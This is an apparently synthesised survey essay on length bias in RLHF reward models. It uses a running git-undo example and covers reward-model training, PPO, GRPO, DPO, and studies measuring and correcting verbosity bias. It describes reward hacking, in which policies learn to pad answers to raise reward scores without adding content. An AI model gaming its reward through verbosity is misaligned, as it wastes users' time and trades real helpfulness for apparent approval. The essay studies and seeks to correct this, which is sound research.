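# Whether removing length bias from reward models makes language models more helpful, and how to measure helpfulness apart from response length

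## Reward models, preference data and why answers grew longer

Length bias is a preference for longer answers (sometimes for shorter ones) that the content of the answers does not justify. It became a problem for language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers usually use to refine a model once it has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the technique an important tool for deploying recent machine-learning systems. From early on, models wrote longer answers after RLHF. Researchers have since developed many methods for removing the length preference from the training signal, but these may make answers shorter without making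 them more helpful.

An example helps to distinguish the two. Git is a program that records successive versions of a set of files, and a commit is one recorded version. Suppose a user asks "How do I undo my last git commit?" and a model could give any of four answers.

| Answer | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Run `git reset --soft HEAD~1`. This removes the last commit and keeps its changes staged. | 15 |
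| Padded | Great question! Undoing a commit is something that many developers need to do from time to time. To undo your last commit, run `git reset --soft HEAD~1`. Running this command removes the last commit and keeps its changes staged. I hope this helps you out! | 45 |
| Warning | Run `git reset --soft HEAD~1`. This removes the last commit and keeps its changes staged. Do not use `--hard` in place of `--soft`: it also deletes those changes from your files, along with any edits you have not committed yet, and those may be unrecoverable. | 45 |
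| Wrong | To undo your last commit, run `git reset --hard HEAD`. Git then steps back to the commit before it and keeps all your changes staged, so nothing is lost. You can safely run this command at any time, and your edits will still be there. | 45 |

The padded answer gives the same facts as the short one and adds only verbosity, meaning words the reader can't use. The warning answer is just as long, but its extra words could keep someone from losing an afternoon's work. The wrong answer is dangerous because `HEAD` refers to the last commit itself, so the command leaves that commit in place and wipes out uncommitted edits.

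### From preference pairs to a score

Each record in preference data contains a prompt $x$, an answer $y_c$ that a rater chose, and an answer $y_r$ that the rater rejected. Developers collect comparisons because judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing an expert answer (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Not every label comes from a person comparing two answers side by side. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used one dataset with human labels (WebGPT), one that took upvotes on Stack Exchange as the label, and one (RLCD) in which a language model wrote the worse answer on instruction, for example after being asked to be unhelpful.

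A reward model turns such choices into a number. The usual recipe, as Lambert describes it, starts from a language model and adds a small final layer that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

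The left side is the probability that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model scores the short git answer 1.0 and the padded one 1.5. The gap of 0.5 implies a 62% chance that a rater picks the padded answer. The loss for that pair is 0.47 if the rater picked the padded answer and 0.97 if the rater picked the short one, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. The formula also doesn't include the rater's reasons, so a choice made for the padding enters the data in the same form as one made for the content.

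The recipe has lasted. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still gives Bradley-Terry as the usual formulation.

### Training a policy on the score

The policy is the model that developers train to earn a high reward. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy samples N answers to the same prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the policy samples the short and the padded git answers, and they get the scores above, the user sees the padded one.

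Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. It starts from a reference model, normally one that has already trained on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. They also found that people liked the summaries better after light optimisation. With more optimisation,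 people's preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Best-of-N moves the output distribution much less. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on its KL divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples.

Two algorithms do most of the work in the studies of length. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra model to predict how much reward to expect, then makes answers that beat the expectation more likely and the others less likely. It clips each update so that no single batch can move the policy far. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, drops the extra model. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the group's:

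$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the group is the four git answers, with invented scores of 1.0 for the short answer, 1.5 for the padded one, 1.6 for the one with the warning and 1.1 for the wrong one. The mean is 1.3, and the advantages are about −1.2, +0.8, +1.2 and −0.8. The update correctly makes the warning answer more likely. It also makes the padded answer more likely and the short one less likely, though both contain the same information. Over thousands of prompts, a small reward for padding can change how a model writes.

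The KL penalty is less common than it used to be. Lambert notes that many adaptations of this code for training reasoning models switch it off.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began with a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for the reward gives

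$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that is very expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

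In DPO, the quantity $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward, so DPO can pick up length bias from the data just as a reward model can. But DPO has no separate score to correct, so a fix has to change the data or the loss.

### Judges and win rates

Testing whether a trained policy has improved takes another round of comparisons. A judge, either a person or a language model, picks the better of two answers, one from the policy and one from a baseline. The win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, people compared the models' summaries with those Reddit users had written of their own posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, won 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size, trained only on example summaries, won 43%.

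Human judges are slow and expensive, and by 2023 language-model judges had become common. These have their own biases, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore showed each pair to Google's PaLM 2 in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. Singhal and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a set of twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, and warned that it might favour long answers. Some papers report a variant of the win rate, such as the "win score" in *ODIN* (2024), which is 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons. A policy with 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 ties has a win rate of 60% but a win score of 80, so the two measures can't be compared directly.

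The same pipeline is still used today, with newer components. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a reward model with the help of written human critiques, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps of GRPO. Four judges, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, compared this policy with one trained on a baseline reward model, using prompts from the Arena-Hard-V2.0 benchmark. The new policy led by an average of 12.92 points. The paper also tracked answer length during training, and the new policy wrote shorter answers than the baseline policy.

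Tracking response length has become common practice because a raw win rate doesn't adjust for it. Several benchmarks now also publish a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the result would have been if both answers were the same length.

### Why the answers grew

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that their policies learned to write longer summaries, even though they had tried to limit the effect of length by using only posts whose human-written summaries ran to 24–48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Length accounted for about a third of their largest model's advantage over its supervised counterpart. They also tested the reward model on pairs in which a person had improved a summary by making it shorter. The reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

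The effect was larger in question answering. Singhal and colleagues found that average answer length rose after PPO from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange questions and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. On two of the three datasets, most of the reward gain came from the extra length. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and *ODIN* describes verbosity as its most common form in practice.

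Raters are part of the reason answers grew longer. Lambert observes that average users often like longer, more complete answers, which can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. But the preference is mild in Singhal and colleagues' datasets, where always picking the longer answer matches the preference label 55.7% to 63.1% of the time, compared with 50% for picking at random. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) credits Eisenstein and colleagues with finding that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight bias like this.

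The amplification probably has two stages. In the first, the reward model lowers its loss by using any feature that helps predict which answer was chosen, and length is about the easiest feature to detect. Recognising that `--hard` destroys uncommitted work requires a good deal of knowledge about Git, but seeing that one answer is three times as long as another requires none. Singhal and colleagues found signs of this when they followed individual training pairs. The reward model scored the two answers about equally on most pairs. Its confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer had won. In the second stage, the policy is trained to raise its score. If an extra paragraph and an extra fact would both do so, the paragraph is easier to add, because the policy can lengthen an answer on any subject but may not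 know the fact.

Length also comes with other surface traits. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks among the traits that reward models can pick up. Lambert prints two answers to a question about what RLHF is, from Tülu 3 models before and after preference training. The earlier answer is four plain paragraphs. The later one is longer, with numbered points and bold headings, but Lambert judges the information in the two to be similar. The later model was trained with a version of DPO that already controlled for length.

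Training with a reward model does not always make answers longer. Eisenstein and colleagues found that tuning summarisers for factual accuracy made their summaries too short, while tuning them for general summary quality made the summaries too verbose. Developers have also trained some recent reward models specifically to have no length bias, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines several of them.

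### The claim under test

The argument for removing length bias is that the reward model scores longer answers too highly, so correcting the scores will lead the policy to improve in more useful ways. This is often treated as obvious, but it depends on four premises.

1. The reward favours length beyond what content justifies. In the git example, the padded answer outscores the short one. A higher score for the warning answer would not count, since its extra words carry something.
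2. A correction can remove the excess and leave the content. The padded answer loses its lead over the short one, and the warning answer keeps its own.
3. A policy trained on the corrected reward improves its content. It gives the warning more often, or the right command more often, and does not simply cut the greeting.
4. The available tests can tell improvement from mere shortening. A policy that moved from the padded answer to the short one should get a different result from a policy that moved from the padded answer to the warning.

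## What counts as length bias in a reward model

The first premise is that reward models score longer answers higher than their content justifies. In papers, "length bias" can mean that longer answers score higher, that lengthening an answer raises its score, or that a wrong answer beats a right one because it is longer. A reward model can show any one of these without the others, so it matters which one a study measured.

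A correlation between length and score is the easiest to find. In the invented scores from the GRPO example, the three 45-word git answers average 1.4, 0.4 more than the 15-word answer. That difference is the combined effect of a bonus for padding, the value of the warning and the penalty for the error.

The causal effect of length is the change in score when an answer gets longer but its content stays the same. The short and padded answers differ only in length and score 1.0 and 1.5, so the effect for this pair is 0.5.

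An unjustified effect is a stricter criterion, requiring that length make a wrong answer outscore a right one. The wrong git answer outscores the short correct one by 1.1 to 1.0, but length may not be the cause, since the reward model might score the wrong command as if it were correct. Scoring a shorter version of the wrong answer would test this: "Run `git reset --hard HEAD`. This removes the last commit and keeps its changes staged." If that version scores 0.6, the reward model ranks the right answer above the wrong one at 15 words, and the extra 30 words reversed the ranking. A penalty on length can also have an unjustified effect, by making a short wrong answer outscore a long right one.

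A reward model's scores can correlate with length even if length has no causal effect on them. Suppose a reward model scores answers only on usable facts, and gives 1.0 to both the short and the padded answer and 1.6 to the one with the warning. In a dataset where most long answers contain something like the warning, reward will rise with length even though padding doesn't raise the score. Singhal and colleagues found a likely case of this in which the correlation was negative. Their reward model, trained on judgements of harmlessness, tended to give lower scores to longer answers to the same prompt (a correlation of about −0.3). They considered this unsurprising because a short reply, such as a refusal, is often harmless.

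Length can also have a causal effect on the score without being correlated with it. Suppose a short answer scores 1.0 and padding adds 0.5. If half of a dataset's long answers are padded ones that score 1.5 and half are wrong ones that score 0.5, the long answers average 1.0, the same as the short answer.

Length can have a causal effect on reward without changing how any right answer ranks against a wrong one. If padding adds 0.1 and the right command adds 2, the right answer always scores higher. But a reward model that passes every test of right against wrong could still train a policy to pad. When every answer in a GRPO group is right, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns even a tiny gap into a full-sized advantage. In a group of two, a short answer scoring 1.0 gets an advantage of −1 and a padded answer scoring 1.1 gets +1. Padding might also raise scores on some questions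 and lower them on others. Its average effect could then be zero, even though length still determined whether the right or wrong answer scored higher when the two were close.

Ranking the wrong command first is much harder to defend than giving the padded answer a small bonus, which someone could justify by saying that answer is friendlier to read. This makes the unjustified effect the strongest evidence for the premise, but also the hardest to collect, because it requires answers that someone can check for correctness.

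### Correlation in the early experiments

Singhal and colleagues wanted to know how much of the reward that a policy gains in PPO comes from longer answers. They worked with 7-billion-parameter Llama models in 2023, so their numbers are history. They sorted answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards within each bucket. The weighted average of those differences is the "non-length reward gain":

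$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$, counting those from both before and after PPO, and $n$ is the total. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82, but only by 0.02 within buckets, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was 27% on RLCD (0.25 of 0.94) and 53% on Stack Exchange (0.48 of 0.89). The Stack Exchange answers were already near the length limit before PPO, which left less room to raise the reward by making them longer.

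On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, answers from before and after PPO differed so much in length that few buckets held enough of both. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the answers closer to their original length. The shares were then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack Exchange.

More fundamentally, the method can't separate useful additions from padding. In the git example, the non-length gain is zero whether a policy moves from the short answer to the padded one or to the one with the warning, because the whole gain lies between buckets in both cases. A low non-length gain means only that the reward rose along with length.

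The second experiment took the reward model away altogether. The policy trained on a reward that depended only on the number of tokens:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This is highest when an answer hits the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack Exchange and 120 on RLCD. The table gives each method's win rate against the supervised starting model, with average length in brackets.

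| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one trained on thousands of human or synthetic preferences. The simulated annotators' liking for length does not seem to fully explain this, because on WebGPT the length-only policy nearly matched the ordinary PPO policy with answers about half as long, and on WebGPT and RLCD it beat the longest-of-8 method with shorter answers. Training for length seems to have changed the answers in other ways too. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty rules out repetition and other degenerate ways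 to add length, so the policy learns to be more descriptive. If so, some of the length was useful, and the correlation between length and reward was partly justified.

They then tried to stop the answers from getting longer. Changes to PPO shortened the answers in most cases but didn't improve them. A stronger KL penalty cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, and the resulting policy won 45% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Rescaling the reward cut WebGPT answers to 128 tokens, and the policy won 49% of comparisons on WebGPT but 41% on RLCD. An explicit length penalty stopped the reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack Exchange. Training with the penalty succeeded on RLCD, where the policy won 44% of comparisons.

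Three methods change the preference data used to train the reward model. Length balancing discards pairs until, at each size of length difference, the longer answer is preferred in half of them. Random pairing adds pairs that label an answer to the prompt, even a rejected one, as better than the chosen answer to a different prompt. A third method keeps only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences and the correlation between its scores and length among answers to the same prompt.

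| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced data | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but left the reward model barely more accurate than chance. On RLCD, it lowered accuracy by 7 points and barely changed the correlation. Some of the lost accuracy may not mean a worse reward model, since the held-out preferences also favor longer responses. Balancing worked better on Stack Exchange, where the policy trained on the balanced reward averaged 148 tokens, against 257 for ordinary PPO, and won 57% of their comparisons. The simulated annotators probably favored longer responses, so that result is stronger than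 it looks. Random pairing also worked on Stack Exchange, winning 58% against ordinary PPO at almost the same length. On RLCD, balancing and random pairing each won only 44%.

DPO also made answers longer, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

### Rewriting answers to isolate length

To find a causal effect, researchers need the same answer at two lengths. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, set out the difference from a correlation formally. The naive estimate takes the average score of the long answers in a dataset and subtracts the average score of the short ones:

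$$\bar r_{\text{long}} - \bar r_{\text{short}}$$

The average treatment effect compares each answer with its own counterpart, where $y^{\text{long}}$ and $y^{\text{short}}$ are two versions that differ only in length:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y^{\text{long}}) - r(x,y^{\text{short}})\big]$$

Nobody has such perfect pairs, so the team asked GPT-4o to rewrite each answer to be longer or shorter and "change *nothing* else". GPT-4o still fixes typos and tidies the formatting, and a reward model may score the answer higher for that. The team therefore has GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice. It lengthens a short answer, then shortens the result, and the team compares these two rewrites because both have had the same tidying.

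One example in the paper is a forum answer about the advantages of solid-state drives. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original, which misspells the plural as "ssd's", at 0.134. It scored a longer rewrite at 0.174 and a shortened version of that rewrite at 0.163. Comparing the long rewrite with the original gives a length effect of 0.040, but comparing it with the shortened version gives 0.010. Across the eight such examples printed in the paper, the average effect drops from about 0.019 to 0.002.

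The correction is exact if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction and the reward for those side effects adds to the reward for everything else. Reber and colleagues tested the method where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the first letter affected a reward model's score. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

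The team applied the double rewrite to several leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than the naive comparison had shown. They concluded that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also tested a reward model built to fix another model's length bias, and found less improvement than the naive comparison suggested.

Causal estimates of length bias are smaller than the apparent bias, but how much smaller is less certain. Lengthening an answer always changes something besides its length, because GPT-4o has to add either padding or detail. The rewrites may also change the length by less than the natural gap between long and short answers, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

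In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same double-rewrite procedure and compared the results with people's choices. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and had three people judge each pair of rewrites. They tested four reward models trained on the widely used, open Skywork preference data, and three language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models favored the verbose version 60.1% of the time. With 100 questions, that is only about two standard errors above an even split, so the preference is real but modest at best. Length was one of the two traits on which the language-model judges' choices differed most from people's.

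These pairs don't hold content fixed either. The paper's sample rewrite adds jogging, cycling, "30 minutes daily" and cortisol to a one-line answer about exercise. Some of that is information a reader might reasonably want.

The same study shows why the size of a causal effect isn't enough to establish bias. Models chose answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, a much stronger preference than they showed for verbose answers. Yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the lists too. Disagreement averaged 39.4% across the five traits studied, which were verbosity, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

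### When length decides between right and wrong

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of an unjustified effect of length. A reward model scored three statements about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to the correct statement, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a wrong copy that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". The wrong copy scored 4.66 when it had an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

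Their benchmark does this on a larger scale by varying correctness and style independently. GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong answers, so a reward model can't usually pick the right one by recognising a stronger writer. The wrong answers are chat answers with false facts planted in them and failed attempts at maths and code problems. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons for each prompt.

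| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

If style had no effect, a reward model would be equally accurate in all nine cells. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average among nearly 40 models in 2024, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. It usually preferred the right answer when both answers had the same style, but did slightly worse than chance when the wrong answer was more elaborate. On hard maths comparisons it scored 28.4%. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, scoring 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones.

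The maths result is the most convincing of these. In the chat portion, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones more than 400, so a long answer with one planted error could still give the reader more correct information than a one-sentence summary does. That defence doesn't apply to a maths answer with the wrong result. The benchmark also can't separate the effect of length from that of Markdown in most of its hard comparisons.

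To check whether this matters for training, Liu and colleagues compared four policies trained with PPO on different reward models. The reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat produced policies whose benchmark scores depended less on style. Across maths, code and safety tasks, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench and its policy's performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), which is suggestive but comes from only four reward models.

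*One Bias After Another* (2026) considers a reward model unbiased if it picks a correct answer over an incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The paper tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct answer and one incorrect answer of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). The same model then expanded the correct answer to about 477 words.

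None of the five met it. Each cell in the table gives the figure before and after the paper's repair. The gap is verbose accuracy minus concise accuracy, in percentage points. The last column gives the rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Gap | Correlation with length |
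|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | +34.2 → +0.8 | 0.61 → 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | −11.8 → −3.0 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | −13.9 → −3.1 | 0.30 → 0.31 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | −25.0 → −6.4 | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | −7.5 → −5.5 | 0.27 → 0.31 |

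DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, has the classic bias towards longer answers. Its score of 83.7% falls to chance level when the correct answer is short. The other four were near the top of the field, and they penalise length on these problems, although their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for it. AllenAI-Llama-8B picks a concise correct answer 81.2% of the time, but a verbose one only 56.2% of the time. Part of this penalty may be fair, because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the expanded answers and could have muddled some steps.

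The same four models still give higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench2, but that may be because longer answers in a general benchmark contain more. On maths, at least, these models do not favour length. A developer who saw only the correlation would conclude that they do and correct for it, which would make their maths errors worse.

The repair works inside the reward model. Just before it outputs a score, the model holds a list of numbers $h$ that represents the answer. The researchers averaged $h$ over verbose correct answers and over concise correct ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, the "probe", that separates verbose from concise. They then removed that direction from every answer:

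$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

If the final layer is linear with weights $w$, this operation changes each score by $-(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. The first factor measures how verbose the answer is in the model's representation, and the second measures how much verbosity raises the score. If verbosity lowers the score, the second factor is negative and the operation raises the scores of verbose answers, so it can correct a bias for or against verbosity.

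The repair closed most of the gap for four of the five models. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement on verbose answers was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. After the repair, DeBERTa scored slightly below chance at both lengths, so its bias was gone but it had no underlying ability to identify better answers.

The effect on actual selection was smaller. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to new GSM8K problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model moved by more than 0.2 points. The newer models' scores already had almost no correlation with length among those 64 natural samples, so there was little length bias to remove. A later re-test in *Reward Bias Substitution* raises another problem, which is that removing the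 bias toward one trait can shift it to another.

The correlation between reward and length also depends on which answers are compared. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, an earlier correction method cut the average correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled answers to all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the average correlation was 0.10 before the correction and 0.12 after it. The same-prompt figures are the relevant ones for training, because best-of-N and GRPO only compare answers to the same prompt.

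### Whether larger models lose the bias

A larger reward model might rely less on length because it can recognise more of what makes an answer good. Singhal and colleagues (2023) saw little sign of this, as going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised accuracy only slightly. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range, training preference models (another name for reward models) with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers labelled by votes. On tests built around well-written but flawed answers, including the planted errors from RM-Bench's chat portion, the loss fell steadily with more data and larger models. They also report that the models became more neutral about style as training scaled up.

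However, scale brought no clear improvement on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the tests, some of which favour longer or richer answers. A reward model that stops favouring length will match the labels in those tests less often, so its score can stall even as the model improves.

The two Skywork-Qwen models in *One Bias After Another* are more directly comparable because they share a training pipeline and differ mainly in size. The 8-billion-parameter model has a weaker correlation with length than the 0.6-billion-parameter one (0.30 against 0.47) and is more accurate overall, but it penalizes verbose correct answers slightly more (13.9 points against 11.8). Size seems to help a reward model judge content, but it doesn't reliably remove a bias for or against length learned from the training data.

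## What helpfulness means: approval, correctness and what readers can do

Whether a reward for length is justified depends on what the reward should track. This is usually taken to be helpfulness, which can mean at least three things. The first is approval, which means that the reader, or a judge standing in for the reader, prefers the answer to the alternative. The second is correctness, which means that the answer is right and includes everything the question calls for. The third is the reader's outcome, which is how much better the reader does afterwards at whatever they were trying to do, minus the time spent reading. Preference data records approval and win rates measure it, so a developer who wants correctness or better outcomes has to hope that they increase with approval.

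They don't in the git example. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) predicts that people read model-written text at about 233 milliseconds a word, or 3.5 seconds for a 15-word answer and 10.5 seconds for a 45-word one. The approval column below uses the invented reward scores from earlier.

| Answer | Approval | Correctness | Reader's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | Correct | Undoes the commit after 3.5 seconds of reading |
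| Padded | 1.5 | Correct, with the same facts | Undoes the commit after 10.5 seconds |
| Warning | 1.6 | Correct and more complete | Undoes the commit after 10.5 seconds, with less risk of losing work |
| Wrong | 1.1 | Wrong | Still has the commit, and loses any uncommitted edits |

If we rank the four answers by approval, the wrong answer comes above the short one. Ranking by correctness puts the wrong answer last but doesn't distinguish the short answer from the padded one. Ranking by what readers can do after reading distinguishes all four.

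Correctness also doesn't settle whether a complete answer should include the warning, since the user never asked about `--hard`. We can decide by looking at the outcome for readers. The extra 30 words take each reader 7 seconds. If the mistake destroys four hours of work, the warning saves more time than it takes as long as it prevents the mistake for more than about one reader in 2,000. It saves no time for someone who already knows the command well.

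Outcomes are expensive to measure, though, and some requests have no outcome that anyone could check. Someone who asks for a birthday poem mostly wants to like it. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case here for measuring outcomes in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, but they also warn that optimising for outcomes alone would be paternalistic.

### Three readings of "independent of length"

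A measure of helpfulness can be independent of length in three ways, and they give different results on the same answers.

One way to measure helpfulness apart from length is to hold length fixed, either by comparing answers of equal length or by estimating what a judge would say if the lengths were equal. Among the three 45-word git answers, a competent judge would pick the one with the warning. But this method can't show that the short answer is better than the padded one, because they differ only in length.

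Another approach is to count content, such as the number of usable facts in each answer. The padded answer then neither gains nor loses credit for its greeting, so it ties with the short answer.

The last is to measure outcomes and treat reading time as a cost:

$$U(y) = B(y) - c\,T(y)$$

Here $B$ is the value of what the reader achieves with answer $y$, $T$ is the time they spend reading it, and $c$ is the value of a unit of their time. Word count doesn't appear in the formula and doesn't need to be corrected for. A longer answer raises $T$ and may raise $B$, and both effects should count. Holding length fixed makes sense when a judge might favour length for its own sake. Timing the reader and checking whether the commit is gone don't have that bias, so correcting these measurements for length would only discard real effects on the reader's time or success. The evaluator still has to choose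 $c$, which is presumably higher for a nurse in the middle of a shift than for someone reading out of curiosity.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) measured what people could do with and without an AI agent. They carried out four administrative tasks, and the analysis compared their times at equal accuracy. The agent reduced total time by 43%. In a task that involved merging policies, the share of correct results rose from 43% to 60%, and the time to reach a correct result fell by 60%. The analysis didn't need to adjust for the length of the agent's output. But the trial compared having the agent with not having it, so it can't show whether shorter output would have helped more.

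Word count doesn't measure reading time very well. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, model-written rewrites were shorter than the human originals but took an estimated 1.6% longer to read per word, so total reading time fell by only 1.2%. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) found that new concepts in an explanation slowed readers in both of the domains it tested, while extra lines slowed them in only one. Researchers can log time directly instead. *Is That Clear?* (2026) did so and found that people took an average of 55.0 seconds to review a model's response if the model had asked them clarifying questions, and 80.7 seconds if it hadn't.

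### Judges who prefer errors to brevity

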